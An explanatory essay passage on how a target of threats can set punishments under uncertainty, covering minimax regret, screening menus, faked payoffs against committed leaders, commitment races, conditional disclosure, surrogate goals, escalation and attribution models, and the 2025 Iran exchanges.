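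Now suppose the gain could be anything from 40 to 400. Ruling out every attack would mean a loss of 200, twice the loss from an attack. The target can compare its options by the worst loss each might bring or by the *regret* each might bring. De Nittis and Trovò define regret as how much worse the defender does than it would have done with the best strategy for the attacker's true payoffs. An option's maximum regret is its largest regret anywhere in the range, and under the minimax regret rule the target chooses the option whose maximum regret is smallest.

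If the target knew the threatener's gain and the gain was below 200, it would spend an amount equal to half the gain to deter the threatener. If the gain was 200 or more, it would spend nothing and accept the loss of 100.

| Punishment | Loss if the gain is 40 | Loss if the gain is 200 | Loss if the gain is 400 | Worst loss | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
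| 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 400 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 180 |
| Best choice if the gain were known | 20 | 100 | 100 | | |

With no punishment, the target regrets its choice most if the threatener's gain turns out to be 40, because it could have prevented the attack for 20. With a punishment of 200, it may pay 100 for forces that fail to deter the threatener and still suffer the attack. With a punishment of 400, it may pay 200 to stop a threatener it could have stopped for 20.

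When the top of the range is below 200, the fixed punishment that deters the greediest type has both the smallest worst loss and the smallest maximum regret. Above 200, not punishing at all is best by both measures.

The target can lower its maximum regret by choosing the size of the punishment at random. Suppose it keeps no punishment one time in five, and otherwise picks a random size between 40 and 200, announcing the result before the threatener decides. Its average loss is then exactly 48 more than the best possible, whatever the threatener's gain. But this is an average over many draws, and a target that draws 120 has to spend 60 and may still be attacked.

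Park rangers face this kind of uncertainty about poachers. They can estimate an area's value to a poacher from the number of animals there, but they may have counted animals in only a small part of the park, and the animals move with the seasons. De Nittis and Trovò describe an algorithm, ARROW, that gives each area an interval of possible payoffs and looks for the patrol plan with the smallest maximum regret. It checks the plan against a sample of payoffs, searches for the payoffs under which the plan does worst, adds them to the sample and repeats.

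### Other ways of being cautious

Minimax regret is only one standard of caution, and others can lead to very different choices. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) compares three standards for a seller who knows only the range of prices a buyer might accept. A ransomware gang has the same problem when it sets a ransom. Suppose the buyer might be willing to pay anything from 1 to 100.

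A seller maximizing its lowest possible revenue charges 1. It always makes a sale but may miss out on 99. A seller minimizing its maximum regret picks a price at random between about 37 and 100. On average it falls no more than about 37 short of the best possible revenue, but it earns nothing from a buyer who would pay only 30. The third seller wants to guarantee the same fraction of the best possible revenue whatever the buyer is willing to pay. By mixing high and low prices, it can guarantee about 18%.

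The lowest revenue depends on the buyers from whom there is little to gain, and the maximum regret depends on those from whom there is most to lose, so choices based on these two standards move towards opposite ends of the range as it grows. Hartline prefers the guaranteed fraction when even the scale of the payoffs is unknown, because it gives equal protection at every scale. Critics object that a ratio depends on where one puts zero, though in many settings the status quo is a natural zero, which for a target would be spending nothing and suffering no attack.

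Under the ratio standard, giving up on deterrence is no longer the best choice when gains range from 40 to 400. With no punishment, the target may lose 100 when it could have lost only 20, which is five times the smallest possible loss. Maintaining a punishment of about 112 adds 56 to the target's losses but never leaves it with more than about 2.8 times the smallest possible loss. A cautious target therefore still has to decide whether to limit its losses, its regret or its proportional error, and here that decision determines whether it punishes at all.

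### Schedules that sort the types

All these rules set the same punishment for every type of adversary. Another approach, from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for people with private information, is to offer a menu from which different types choose different options.

The standard illustration is a seller of wine who can't tell a connoisseur from a casual drinker. Suppose the casual drinker would pay up to 10 for an ordinary bottle, and the connoisseur would pay up to 16 for it and 40 for a fine one. If the seller charged 10 and 40, the connoisseur would buy the ordinary bottle and gain 6. To sell the fine wine, the seller can charge at most 34 for it. Bourlès (2023), in *Theory of incentives*, uses "self-selection constraint" for the condition that each buyer must prefer the bottle meant for them, and "informational rent" for the 6 that the connoisseur keeps.

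The rent exists only because the seller can't tell the buyers' types apart. Threateners whose types are hidden can benefit in the same way. In the first section, a type with a benefit of 90 faced the fixed punishment of 50 and made a net gain of 40. That type would have gained nothing if the target could have recognized it and punished it by 90.

A menu sorts people more precisely than a single offer, but the sorting has a cost. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) calls this the screening cost and describes the usual trade-off, in which a single contract avoids it but treats some types inefficiently. With a menu, the wine seller might make the ordinary bottle slightly worse so that the connoisseur is less tempted by it and will pay more for the fine one. The casual drinker then gets worse wine than the seller could profitably have provided.

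A target's menu is a schedule of punishments for different offences. Suppose the target loses 30 from a small attack and 100 from a large one. An ordinary threatener gains 20 from a small attack and 50 from a large one, and a greedy threatener gains 100 and 180. As before, keeping punishments ready lowers the target's payoff by half the size of the largest one.

| Punishment for a small / large attack | Ordinary type | Greedy type | Target's loss (ordinary / greedy) |
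|---|---|---|---|
| None | large attack | large attack | 100 / 100 |
| 110 / 110 | no attack | large attack | 55 / 155 |
| 25 / 110 | no attack | small attack | 55 / 85 |
| 105 / 185 | no attack | no attack | 92.5 / 92.5 |

The flat punishment of 110 makes a small attack unprofitable for the greedy type, so it launches a large one instead. If the target punishes small attacks less, the greedy type gains 75 from a small attack and 70 from a large one, so it chooses the small one. Whichever type it faces, the target loses less this way than by deterring every attack. This graded schedule has a margin of 5 at each point where a type might switch its choice. If the greedy type's gain from a large attack were 190 instead of 180, it would launch a large attack and the target would lose 155.

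*A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) finds that marginal deterrence can justify punishments that rise more steeply with harm, provided that the chance of catching an offender is the same for every act. If the authorities can set their enforcement effort separately for each act, the best punishments are equal, and presumably the differences in effort steer people away from the more harmful acts.

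Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, find that for less harmful acts the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that the law should allow some very minor acts. A target following this advice would ignore the smallest provocations, though a target of extortion may see no reason to tolerate even small demands.

### Too pessimistic, or not pessimistic enough?

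Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, objects that the worst-case standard often can't distinguish good rules from bad ones. In the example with gains up to 400, punishments of 200 and 400 both have a worst loss of 200, so a target considering only the worst loss would have no reason to prefer either. Yet the smaller punishment is never worse, and it does better whenever the gain is 200 or less.

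Kambhampati proposes breaking such ties by comparing the next-worst case, then the one after that, and so on. This rules out choices like the punishment of 400. It can also change how a cautious designer handles information rents. In one model, a seller like the wine merchant who follows the strictest version of the rule never makes the ordinary bottle worse to get more from the connoisseur, because the rule gives priority to the buyers the seller earns least from. But in a model of a firm providing a public good, the same rule can be very wasteful, because the firm almost never provides the good when the number of people is large.

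Breaking ties does not help if the worst case is very unlikely. Suppose nine in ten threateners gain 60 or less and one in ten gains as much as 400. The target loses 30 by maintaining a punishment of 60, which lets through one attack in ten, for an average loss of 40. Under minimax regret, the target chooses no punishment and is certain to lose 100. The punishment of 60 has the lower average loss unless more than seven threateners in ten gain more than 60. A target with even a vague idea of how common these high-gain threateners are would be ignoring useful information if it considered only the range of possible gains.

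A range can also be too narrow. If the target is confident that no gain exceeds 60 and the true figure is 70, it loses 30 on a punishment that deters nobody, for a total loss of 130. In *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026), the result of each side's choices may still be random after both have moved, and the follower may care about risk as well as its average payoff. Two threateners with the same expected gain may then respond differently to the same commitment, so the range needs to cover their attitudes to risk too.

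The target could add a margin on top of the range, but it would still have to choose the margin's size. Raising the punishment from 60 to 70 lowers the target's payoff by 5, so it is worthwhile if it prevents an attack more than one time in twenty. The target therefore needs to know roughly how likely it is that the threatener's gain lies between 60 and 70, and using a range was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary. The evidence for it comes largely from the threatener's past behaviour, which the threatener may have chosen knowing the target would use it as evidence.

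## Whether the threatener can hide its payoffs or commit first

A calibrated response works only if the threatener's behaviour stays the same while the target calibrates against it. A threatener that knows what the target is doing can disrupt the calibration by acting as though its payoffs were different, or by committing to a course of action first and leaving the target to adapt.

### Reasons to mislead

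In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why two rational states would fight when a settlement would leave both better off. Suppose they dispute territory worth $100, and a war would cost each $20. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division can give both that much. If they shared their military secrets and found that the odds were even, each would expect only $30 from a war, and any division that gave each more than $30 would be better for both.

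States in a dispute don't share their secrets because each wants the best possible terms. A state can get better terms by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight. It may instead hide its strength if revealing it would help the other side prepare.

Telling the other side what you would fight for does not help. In Fearon's model, one state seizes some territory and the other decides whether to accept the loss or go to war. If the second state can first make an announcement that doesn't affect its payoffs, the first seizes the same amount regardless of the announcement, at least when it doesn't choose how much to seize at random. If fierce announcements led to smaller seizures, every state would make them, including those that would never fight.

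In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a state has to do something a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilizing its troops. Fearon points out that such signals can raise the risk of war.

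A threatener's best lie depends on how the target decides. If the target gives way only to determined opponents, the threatener should exaggerate its determination. If the target uses the probability rule, the threatener should understate its gain from a surrender, because the target gives in more often to threateners that seem to gain little.

### Passing for a milder type

Suppose the fair outcome is worth 5 to the threatener, a refusal is worth 0, and the target's surrender is worth 9. If the target knew these payoffs, the probability rule would keep the threatener's expected payoff slightly below 5. But if the threatener convinces the target that surrender is worth only 6 to it, the target gives in about 5/6 of the time. The threatener's expected payoff is then about 5/6 × 9 = 7.5, which is 50% more than the fair outcome.

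This can happen when the threatener demands a favour or a change of policy, because the target cannot see what the demand is worth to the threatener, but not in a game about dividing $10, where the target can see what is left for the other player.

A threatener may have to give up some profit to keep up the disguise. If the target offers to sell the favour for 7, a threatener that values it at 9 has to turn down a profit of 2 to keep appearing to value it at 6. The lie is still worthwhile in this example because it raises the threatener's expected payoff from a single demand by 2.5.

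### Faking payoffs to a committed leader

Computer scientists have worked out how far such pretence can go against a leader that commits to the best strategy for the payoffs it believes the follower has. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that can be read as a dispute over a prize worth 1 to each side. The target, as leader, commits to handing over the prize with some probability and keeping it otherwise. The threatener, as follower, accepts or attacks before learning whether it will get the prize. An attack leaves the target with nothing and gives the threatener *α*, so the target has to hand over the prize with probability *α* to prevent one.

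If *α* is really 0.1, the target can keep the prize nine times in ten. But if the threatener always behaves as though an attack were worth 0.9, the target hands over the prize nine times in ten. This raises the threatener's true payoff from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowers the target's from 0.9 to 0.1. The closer *α* is to zero, the larger the factor by which the threatener can multiply its payoff, and that factor has no upper limit.

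Invented payoffs cannot push the target below its *maximin value*, the most it can guarantee itself however the threatener replies, because the target could always do better by playing safe. The threatener can bring about any outcome that gives the target at least this much by acting as though it would respond in the most damaging way to every commitment except the one it wants. The target might notice that no consistent set of payoffs could explain such replies, but Birmpas and colleagues show that the threatener can do as well with replies that look consistent, and can quickly compute the best payoffs to fake.

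In the dispute over the prize, the threatener can always attack, so the target's maximin value is zero and the limit gives it no protection. The same is true for Bob, since Alice can destroy everything he has.

Chen, Deng and Li (2022), in *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games*, extend the analysis to games in which the players move several times. In one example, a follower raises its payoff from 3 to 4 by misreporting its preferences. If the leader can't randomize, the maximin value is again the only limit. If the leader can randomize, there are further limits; for example, it will not randomize between two courses of action unless it expects the same payoff from both. Even so, a follower can gain at least as much by lying when the leader can randomize as when it can't.

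Both studies assume the leader takes the follower's behaviour at face value. Chen and colleagues think this can happen when the leader deals with huge numbers of followers at once, as an online shop does with customers who change credit cards to avoid personalized prices. A government facing one familiar enemy is more likely to be suspicious.

A follower can also deceive a leader without reporting anything. In *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024), the leader sees only its own results and gradually settles on the action that has worked best. A follower that knows the leader's payoffs can choose its replies so that the leader settles on the outcome the follower prefers.

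Leaders can also mislead followers. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), the leader first gives the follower high payoffs from one option, so that the follower's record of past results favours it. The leader then switches to a strategy under which that option is no longer the follower's best. In games that meet certain conditions, this gives the leader a higher total payoff than the best fixed commitment. A target could likewise reward restraint for a while and then stop. Either side therefore takes a risk when it learns from the other's behaviour.

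One defence is to commit beforehand to a strategy for each type the threatener might imitate. The leader in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) does this, knowing that the follower will imitate whichever type suits it best. If the target can vary only how often it gives in, this policy reduces to a single rate, because every type wants the target to give in as often as possible and would imitate whichever type got the highest rate. With types between 6 and 9, the highest safe rate is just under 5/9, the same rate that a target with no idea of the type would choose. To treat types differently, the target needs a second choice that matters more to some types than to others, such as separate punishments for small and large attacks.

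### When neither side will adapt

A target that always refuses makes threats unprofitable for a threatener that takes this into account. A commenter on *How to Give in to Threats without Incentivizing Them* objected that threateners have the same reason to ignore the target's policy as targets have to ignore threats. If Alice is certain to threaten Bob regardless of his policy, and Bob adapts to hers, he will give in.

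If Bob's refusal is fixed and Alice adapts, she makes no threat. If her threat is fixed and he adapts, he pays her $1,000. If neither adapts, she presses the button, which costs her $500 and him $10,000. So each wants to stay fixed while the other adapts, as in Chicken. By the break-even calculation in the first section, a fixed threat is profitable for Alice if the chance that Bob will adapt is more than one in three. These figures don't favour Bob, who loses 20 times as much as Alice if neither adapts.

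The commenter accepted that some factors, such as cooperation among targets, might favour a world without threats, but thought that others might favour a world with them. If more than two-thirds of targets refused every threat and Alice could not tell which ones would refuse, she would lose money on average by threatening people at random. But if the button cost her only $50, more than 95% of targets would have to refuse for her to lose money on average.

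Both sides may also commit before either can see what the other has done. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may lock in their demands before discovering that the demands are incompatible. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if this happened, but an opponent that knew about the promise could exploit it by demanding more.

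*Boomerang*, a proposed protocol for avoiding some of these races, makes everyone wait before a commitment becomes binding. After the delay, each party confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can base this decision on what the others have decided. The protocol can't help if a party can bind itself without using it.

### Stones and boulders

Samin answers the objection by asking why the threatener is unresponsive. In this debate, a "stone" is a player whose behaviour does not depend on yours, such as a rock with a demand for $9 out of $10 painted on it. A player that takes the best available deal accepts the remaining $1, so the rock gets $9. Against Samin's rule, the rock averages just under $5, so nobody gains by imitating it.

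A commenter pointed out that drivers do swerve when a boulder rolls towards them, which gives threateners a reason to look like boulders. Samin replied that a driver should swerve for a natural boulder, because swerving doesn't cause more boulders to fall. But if someone has turned himself into a boulder because he expects some people to swerve, he is making a threat, and the driver should treat it as one, even if the threatener never considered how this particular driver would react.

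The same test applies to rent and to the mortgage in the earlier objection. A landlord evicts a non-paying tenant so it can rent to someone who will pay, so refusing to pay is a mistake unless the landlord has deliberately changed its own incentives to make eviction look worthwhile.

Threateners can also use other people as stones. Another commenter gave the example of customer service staff who have no authority to negotiate and whose job is to send complainants away with nothing. A third replied that what matters is who sent the stone, since the sender collects the gain.

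Samin's test gives the target a reason to refuse, but it doesn't fully remove the symmetry between threat and refusal. Alice could say that Bob's fixed refusal is also a stone, made to influence people like her. One possible answer is that in a world without threats, which is Elhauge's baseline, Bob would keep his $1,000 and Alice would not spend $500 to ruin him, so only her policy is contrived. This is a good reason to blame Alice, but it deters her only if she expects Bob to act on it.

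The test also requires the target to know how its opponent became unresponsive, which is often as well hidden as the payoffs. Suppose you lose 1 by swerving and 100 by crashing. A driver disguised as a boulder gains 5 if you swerve, loses 100 if you don't, and gets nothing by staying at home. To deter such drivers, you have to swerve slightly less than 100/105 (about 95%) of the time. If you can't tell them from real boulders, you will also crash into about one real boulder in 21, which raises your average loss per real boulder from 1 to about 5.7. Deterrence is worthwhile only if you would otherwise meet at least nearly five disguised drivers for every real boulder. If disguised drivers are rarer than that, always swerving is better, even though you will sometimes be exploited.

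### Exchanging secrets for commitments

When parties can prove their payoffs, the strong ones normally do, and the rest then have to disclose theirs too, because others take silence as a sign of weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a case in which this does not happen. One country offers to divide a territory, and the other can accept or go to war. The second country knows whether its army is strong, but it also has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors who came to assess the army would also discover where the weak point is.

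Suppose the first country would gain 10 by attacking the weak point and lose 12 by attacking the wrong place. With no information, it has an even chance of finding the weak point and would lose 1 on average, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would know where to attack and would gain 10. A strong country may therefore refuse inspections, even though refusing makes it look weak. The first country then offers it too little, and they go to war.

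DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure depend on the other side's commitments. Each side uses a device, such as a computer program, that examines the other side's device before deciding what to reveal and how to act. The second country's device reveals its secrets only if the first country's device will keep to the agreed division and not attack the weak point. If either side's device differs from what they agreed, the other side's device reveals nothing and punishes that side. They prove that this can sustain any achievable outcome in which each type of player gets at least what it could secure while the others were punishing it.

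The same approach could reduce the losses from caution under the probability rule. A target could give in about 5/9 of the time to a threatener that proves nothing, but about 5/6 of the time to one that proves it would gain only 6 from a surrender. An honest opponent with a mistaken idea of fairness would then have a reason to disclose its payoff, and a threatener that would gain 9 could no longer convincingly pretend to be one.

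But the theorem doesn't rule out extortion. Alice can punish Bob by taking everything he has, so an outcome in which he pays her $1,000 meets the theorem's condition. Verified disclosure prevents fights that start because the parties misjudged each other, but it doesn't determine who gives way to whom.

It also requires transparency and an ability to commit, and DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had enough of either. Someone who reads a program to check its commitments may also find the secrets it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest letting copies of AI agents inspect one another inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out forbidden information. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different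 parties' commitment systems may be incompatible.

### Making failed threats less harmful

Another approach is to limit the damage when people carry out threats. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they were already using. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as the war would have.

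One way to do this is with a *surrogate goal*, something harmless that the target starts to care about so that threateners will threaten it instead. Suppose Bob gives Alice a dummy button that costs her $450 to press and does nothing else. He makes himself care about it enough to pay equally often whichever button she threatens to press. Alice now prefers to threaten him with the dummy, because if he refuses, pressing it costs her $50 less than pressing the original button.

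If Bob pays 30% of the time, Alice would lose money on either threat, an average of $50 with the real button and $15 with the dummy. If she makes a threat anyway, Bob's average loss falls from $7,300 to $300, not counting his new dislike of seeing the dummy pressed. But he must keep paying 30% of the time even though a refusal no longer ruins him. If Alice suspects that he will refuse more often, she will go back to the real button.

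The Center on Long-Term Risk warns of a similar problem on the other side, where a party that expects conflict to do less damage may demand more. Before agreeing to the change, its opponent will want some assurance that this won't happen. Surrogate goals may also work only if the parties adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, use programs that can renegotiate. In their example, two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its employer's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both people get nothing. A renegotiating program first checks the outcome if both sides kept their original demands. If that outcome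 would be wasteful and the other program proposes the same improvement, both adopt it. Otherwise both keep their original demands.

A player loses nothing by being willing to renegotiate as long as the other side doesn't respond by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each player is certain the other won't. The players could still disagree about which improvement to choose, so each program can specify a set of acceptable outcomes. Under further assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player can then expect at least the payoff from its least favourite efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, that payoff is 1 for each player, the same as from giving in completely.

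Bob's least favourite efficient outcome is paying $1,000, and Alice's is making no threat. With the guarantee, he never loses more than $1,000, but she no longer loses anything when he refuses. In the probability rule, *X* has risen to *F*, so her threat is profitable if Bob ever gives in, however often he refuses. A safe Pareto improvement can save him from ruin and still leave him facing more threats, unless he never pays or finds another way to make her lose something when a threat fails.

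### What disguise does to each response

Disguising payoffs does the most damage to the probability rule, because that rule improves on flat refusal by being lenient to threateners that seem to gain little. Gain-based punishment has the same weakness, since an offender keeps any gain it hides. Plain tit-for-tat does not estimate payoffs, so the opponent has no estimate to distort. A player using generous tit-for-tat can be fooled about how much forgiveness is safe, and an opponent may also pass off deliberate defections as accidents.

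Matching the harm done and threatening far more than any likely gain are both safer against a threatener that understates its gain, because neither depends on what the threatener seems to want. But a threatener can undermine the threat of a huge punishment by pretending not to fear it. If the target retaliates in limited steps, the threatener has to suffer real damage to keep up this pretence. A margin for error protects against disguised payoffs only if the target didn't base its range of possible payoffs on behaviour the threatener could fake.

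A threatener that irrevocably commits first can defeat all of these responses, including the largest punishments, because it learns of them too late to be deterred.

The results on faked payoffs are mathematical proofs, so the remaining uncertainty is about how real threateners behave. An experiment could give people private payoffs, tell them that the target gives in less often to those who seem to gain more, and count how many imitate a milder type. A second experiment could let either side pay to fix its strategy in advance. Threateners who know that the target refuses contrived demands will stop paying to commit if Samin is right, but will pay to commit earlier if the symmetry objection is right. Government archives can show what leaders privately wanted and what they told their opponents, as the German cables of July 1914 do, but they cover only the crises that someone thought worth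 recording.

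## Whether punishing too much starts an escalation

The break-even formulas count the threatener's losses from punishment but leave out what happens next. The threatener may retaliate, and the target then has to decide whether to respond again. If each response is larger or riskier than the last, the conflict escalates, and both sides can lose far more than the original demand was worth. A target that overshoots to deter every possible type of threatener has to take this danger into account.

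### Holding out while the risk grows

In brinkmanship, both sides risk a disaster that neither chooses, each hoping the other will back down first. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Such standoffs can lead to deadly accidents. After the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in early 2020, Iranian forces on high alert accidentally shot down a Ukrainian passenger plane, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Between United States and Iran*.

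In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) work out how far each side should let a confrontation escalate before giving in, when neither knows at what level disaster will occur. If disaster comes before either side gives in, both get nothing. Otherwise, the side that gives in gets 1, and the other gets 1 plus its stake. Each side knows only its own stake.

A side with stake *x* should hold out until the expected gain from waiting a little longer no longer exceeds the expected loss. The expected gain is *x* times the chance that the other side gives in during that time. The expected loss is the chance of disaster during that time multiplied by the safe payoff of 1 that the side would lose.

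Suppose stakes are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Solving this condition shows that a side with stake *x* will hold out until its chance of having avoided disaster has fallen to (1 − *x*)*e*ˣ. For a stake of one-half that is 82%, so the side is willing to run an 18% risk. The confrontation ends when the side with the smaller stake gives in. The smaller of two such stakes has density 2(1 − *x*), so the chance of a peaceful end is

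2 ∫₀¹ (1 − *x*)² *e*ˣ d*x* = 4*e* − 10 ≈ 0.873

If stakes instead range from 0 to 2, a side at the same point in the range holds out until its chance of having avoided disaster has fallen to the square of the earlier figure. The chance of peace becomes (3*e*² − 19)/4, or about 0.792.

| Side's position in the range of stakes | Risk it will run, stakes from 0 to 1 | Risk it will run, stakes from 0 to 2 |
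|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way up | 4% | 7% |
| Halfway up | 18% | 32% |
| Nine-tenths of the way up | 75% | 94% |
| **Chance of peace between two sides** | **87%** | **79%** |

With stakes from 0 to 1, each side expects a payoff of about 1.15 from the contest, less than the 1.25 each would get on average if they tossed a coin to decide who gives in. A more valuable prize can leave both sides worse off. If larger stakes become more common, so that the average stake rises from one-half to two-thirds, the chance of peace can fall to 0.81 and each side's expected payoff to 1.12.

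Sorokin and Winter vary the stakes, not the size of a punishment, so the effect of punishing too much depends on how punishment changes the contest. If punishment only makes each step more dangerous, the chance of peace stays the same, because both sides give in earlier and accept the same total risk. By the same reasoning, hotlines and buffer zones don't make peace more likely if they only make each step less dangerous.

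Punishment can also make the disaster worse. Only the ratio between the prize and the loss from disaster matters here, so doubling that loss has the same effect as halving the stakes. With stakes from 0 to 2, doubling the loss cuts the chance of disaster from 20.8% to 12.7%, as supporters of massive retaliation would expect. But the expected damage to each side rises from about 0.21 to 0.25, because the disaster is twice as bad.

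Heavy punishment is most dangerous if it raises the stakes, for example by making it humiliating to back down. Punishment that takes away what the winner has gained lowers them. Sorokin and Winter's example is sanctions triggered by gains taken by force. If the prospect of sanctions halved stakes that ranged from 0 to 2, the chance of peace would rise from 79% to 87%. This supports gain-based punishment even if it does not deter the original offence.

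### Knowing one's own stakes

A government may not know how much it would gain, on balance, from taking and holding a disputed strait. Sorokin and Winter's main result is that peace becomes more likely if both sides assess their own stakes more accurately, as long as the sides start out alike and their stakes are independent.

| Range of stakes | Chance of peace if each side knows only the average | Chance of peace if each side knows its own stake |
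|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.800 | 0.873 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.667 | 0.792 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.286 | 0.533 |

A side that learns it has little to gain concedes sooner, and one that learns it has a lot to gain holds out longer. The earlier concessions have more effect on how long the confrontation lasts, because it ends as soon as one side concedes. Learning also raises both sides' expected payoffs.

If only one side learns more, a small improvement in its information still makes peace more likely when the two sides start out alike, but it can have the opposite effect when they don't. Suppose one side knows its stake exactly, while the other has such poor information that it nearly always estimates one-half. The poorly informed side gives in almost at once against most opponents, and the chance of peace exceeds 99.99%. In situations close to this one, giving that side slightly better information can lower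 the chance of peace.

This limits how useful the result is to a target of threats, whose position usually differs from the threatener's. The target also mainly wants to know the threatener's payoffs, and Sorokin and Winter make no claim about revealing those.

### Hitting the wrong party

In 1998, two sixteen-year-olds in San Francisco and an eighteen-year-old Israeli broke into American military computers while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq. American investigators traced the attacks to Abu Dhabi and at first blamed Iraq. A strike team sent to Abu Dhabi found a room full of servers that the hackers had used to route their traffic.

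*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) retells this case and models a defender that faces several possible attackers. The defender has imperfect evidence of whether an attack took place and who was responsible. It gains by retaliating against the guilty party and loses by retaliating against an innocent one.

In this model, every potential attacker attacks less often if the defender becomes more willing to retaliate. Each attacker can hope that another will be blamed, so deterring one makes the others more suspect and deters them too. Adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's arsenal also strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because the defender may be tempted to use it when unsure who is guilty.

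Firmness can backfire when the evidence is weak. A potential attacker compares its gain from attacking with the *increase* in its risk of punishment if it attacks, which is Myerson's point about punishing the peaceful. In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, a single potential attacker has the chance to attack half the time. Weak evidence of an attack appears a third of the time, whether or not there was one. Strong evidence appears half the time after an attack and a sixth of the time otherwise.

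| Defender's policy | Chance of retaliation after an attack | Chance of retaliation without an attack | Increase in risk from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide case by case (retaliate half the time after either kind of evidence) | 42% | 25% | 17 points |
| Commit in advance (never retaliate after weak evidence, three times in four after strong evidence) | 37.5% | 12.5% | 25 points |

Half of the attacker's possible types would gain from an attack only a quarter of what they would lose from retaliation. These types attack when the defender decides case by case. Under the other policy, they expect to do equally well whether or not they attack, so a defender that retaliates slightly more often after strong evidence deters them. This defender suffers half as many attacks as one that decides case by case, and it retaliates less often overall.

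Better intelligence can also backfire. In another example, a defender learns to detect every attack by one attacker but sometimes blames a second attacker for them. The defender becomes less sure of the second attacker's guilt and stops retaliating against it, so the second attacker attacks more often. The defender then becomes less sure of the first attacker's guilt too. In the end, the defender never retaliates, and both attack at every opportunity.

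Baliga and colleagues leave out the possibility that the punished party hits back, though they point out that a country which blames the wrong party may provoke it to retaliate, and that attacks could then spread from one country to another. Their argument for firmness and heavier weapons therefore applies best to attackers that can't or won't respond.

### Matching force by feel

Even a target that wants to match an attack exactly may hit harder than it intends. Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues tested this in *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003) by having pairs of volunteers take turns pressing on each other's fingers through a device that measured the force. The experimenters told each volunteer to press exactly as hard as the other had just pressed, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose by an average of 38% per turn.

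The volunteers weren't trying to win. People feel a force they produce themselves as weaker than an equal force from outside, probably because the brain predicts the sensation and discounts it. When volunteers in a second experiment tried to match a force from a machine, they pressed too hard with a finger but were much more accurate when using a joystick to control the force.

A bias of this size could push a carefully chosen response outside the safe range, which in the simple model of firmness and restraint ran from half the size of the attack to its full size. If a target aimed for 0.8 times the attack but hit 38% harder than it meant to, its reply would be 1.1 times the attack, and an accident would lead to ever larger blows. To stay within the safe range, it would have to aim for between 0.36 and 0.72.

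This illusion may not affect governments, because they don't judge missile strikes by touch and the joystick result suggests that it fades when people act through a machine. The experiment is better evidence that two sides can escalate while both sincerely try to match each other. Governments may still underrate the harm they do, because they usually see their own casualties more clearly than the other side's.

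### When the punished can punish back

The economist Nikos Nikiforakis studied revenge in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games* (2008). In a public-goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common fund, which pays out equally to everyone. The group does best if everybody contributes, but each member does best by keeping the money. Earlier experiments had found that people contribute more when members can pay to reduce the earnings of low contributors.

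Nikiforakis added another stage in which people who had been punished could pay to punish their punishers. They did so after about a quarter of punishments. Members who contributed became less willing to punish those who didn't, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than in games without punishment.

Much of the damage arose because people feared escalation and punished too little, which benefited free riders. The experiment allowed only one round of revenge each time, so it can't show how long a feud would last. The players also chose how harshly to punish, so it isn't a clean test of whether harsher punishments provoke more revenge.

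### Al Udeid, June 2025

The exchanges between Iran, Israel and the United States involved much higher stakes. In June 2025, during a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, American aircraft dropped 14 large bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. The next day Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Iranian officials said the number of missiles matched the number of American bombs.

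Iran's attack matched the number of American bombs but did less harm. It caused no casualties, whereas the American bombs hit some of Iran's most important facilities. Jewish Virtual Library's *The U.S.-Israeli Joint War on Iran* says that Iran had reportedly warned Qatar and the United States in advance. President Trump brokered a ceasefire on June 24, and both sides claimed victory.

Iran's mild reply at Al Udeid may have made it easier to stop, because Iran could say it had answered in kind without giving the United States a strong reason to strike again. But Iran may also have lacked the means to do much more. The ceasefire left the disputes over its nuclear programme and missiles unresolved, and the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. These events don't show whether restraint was the better choice. It may have prevented heavier American bombing in 2025, but it may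 also have taught the United States and Israel that they could bomb Iran at little risk, and so helped cause the second war.

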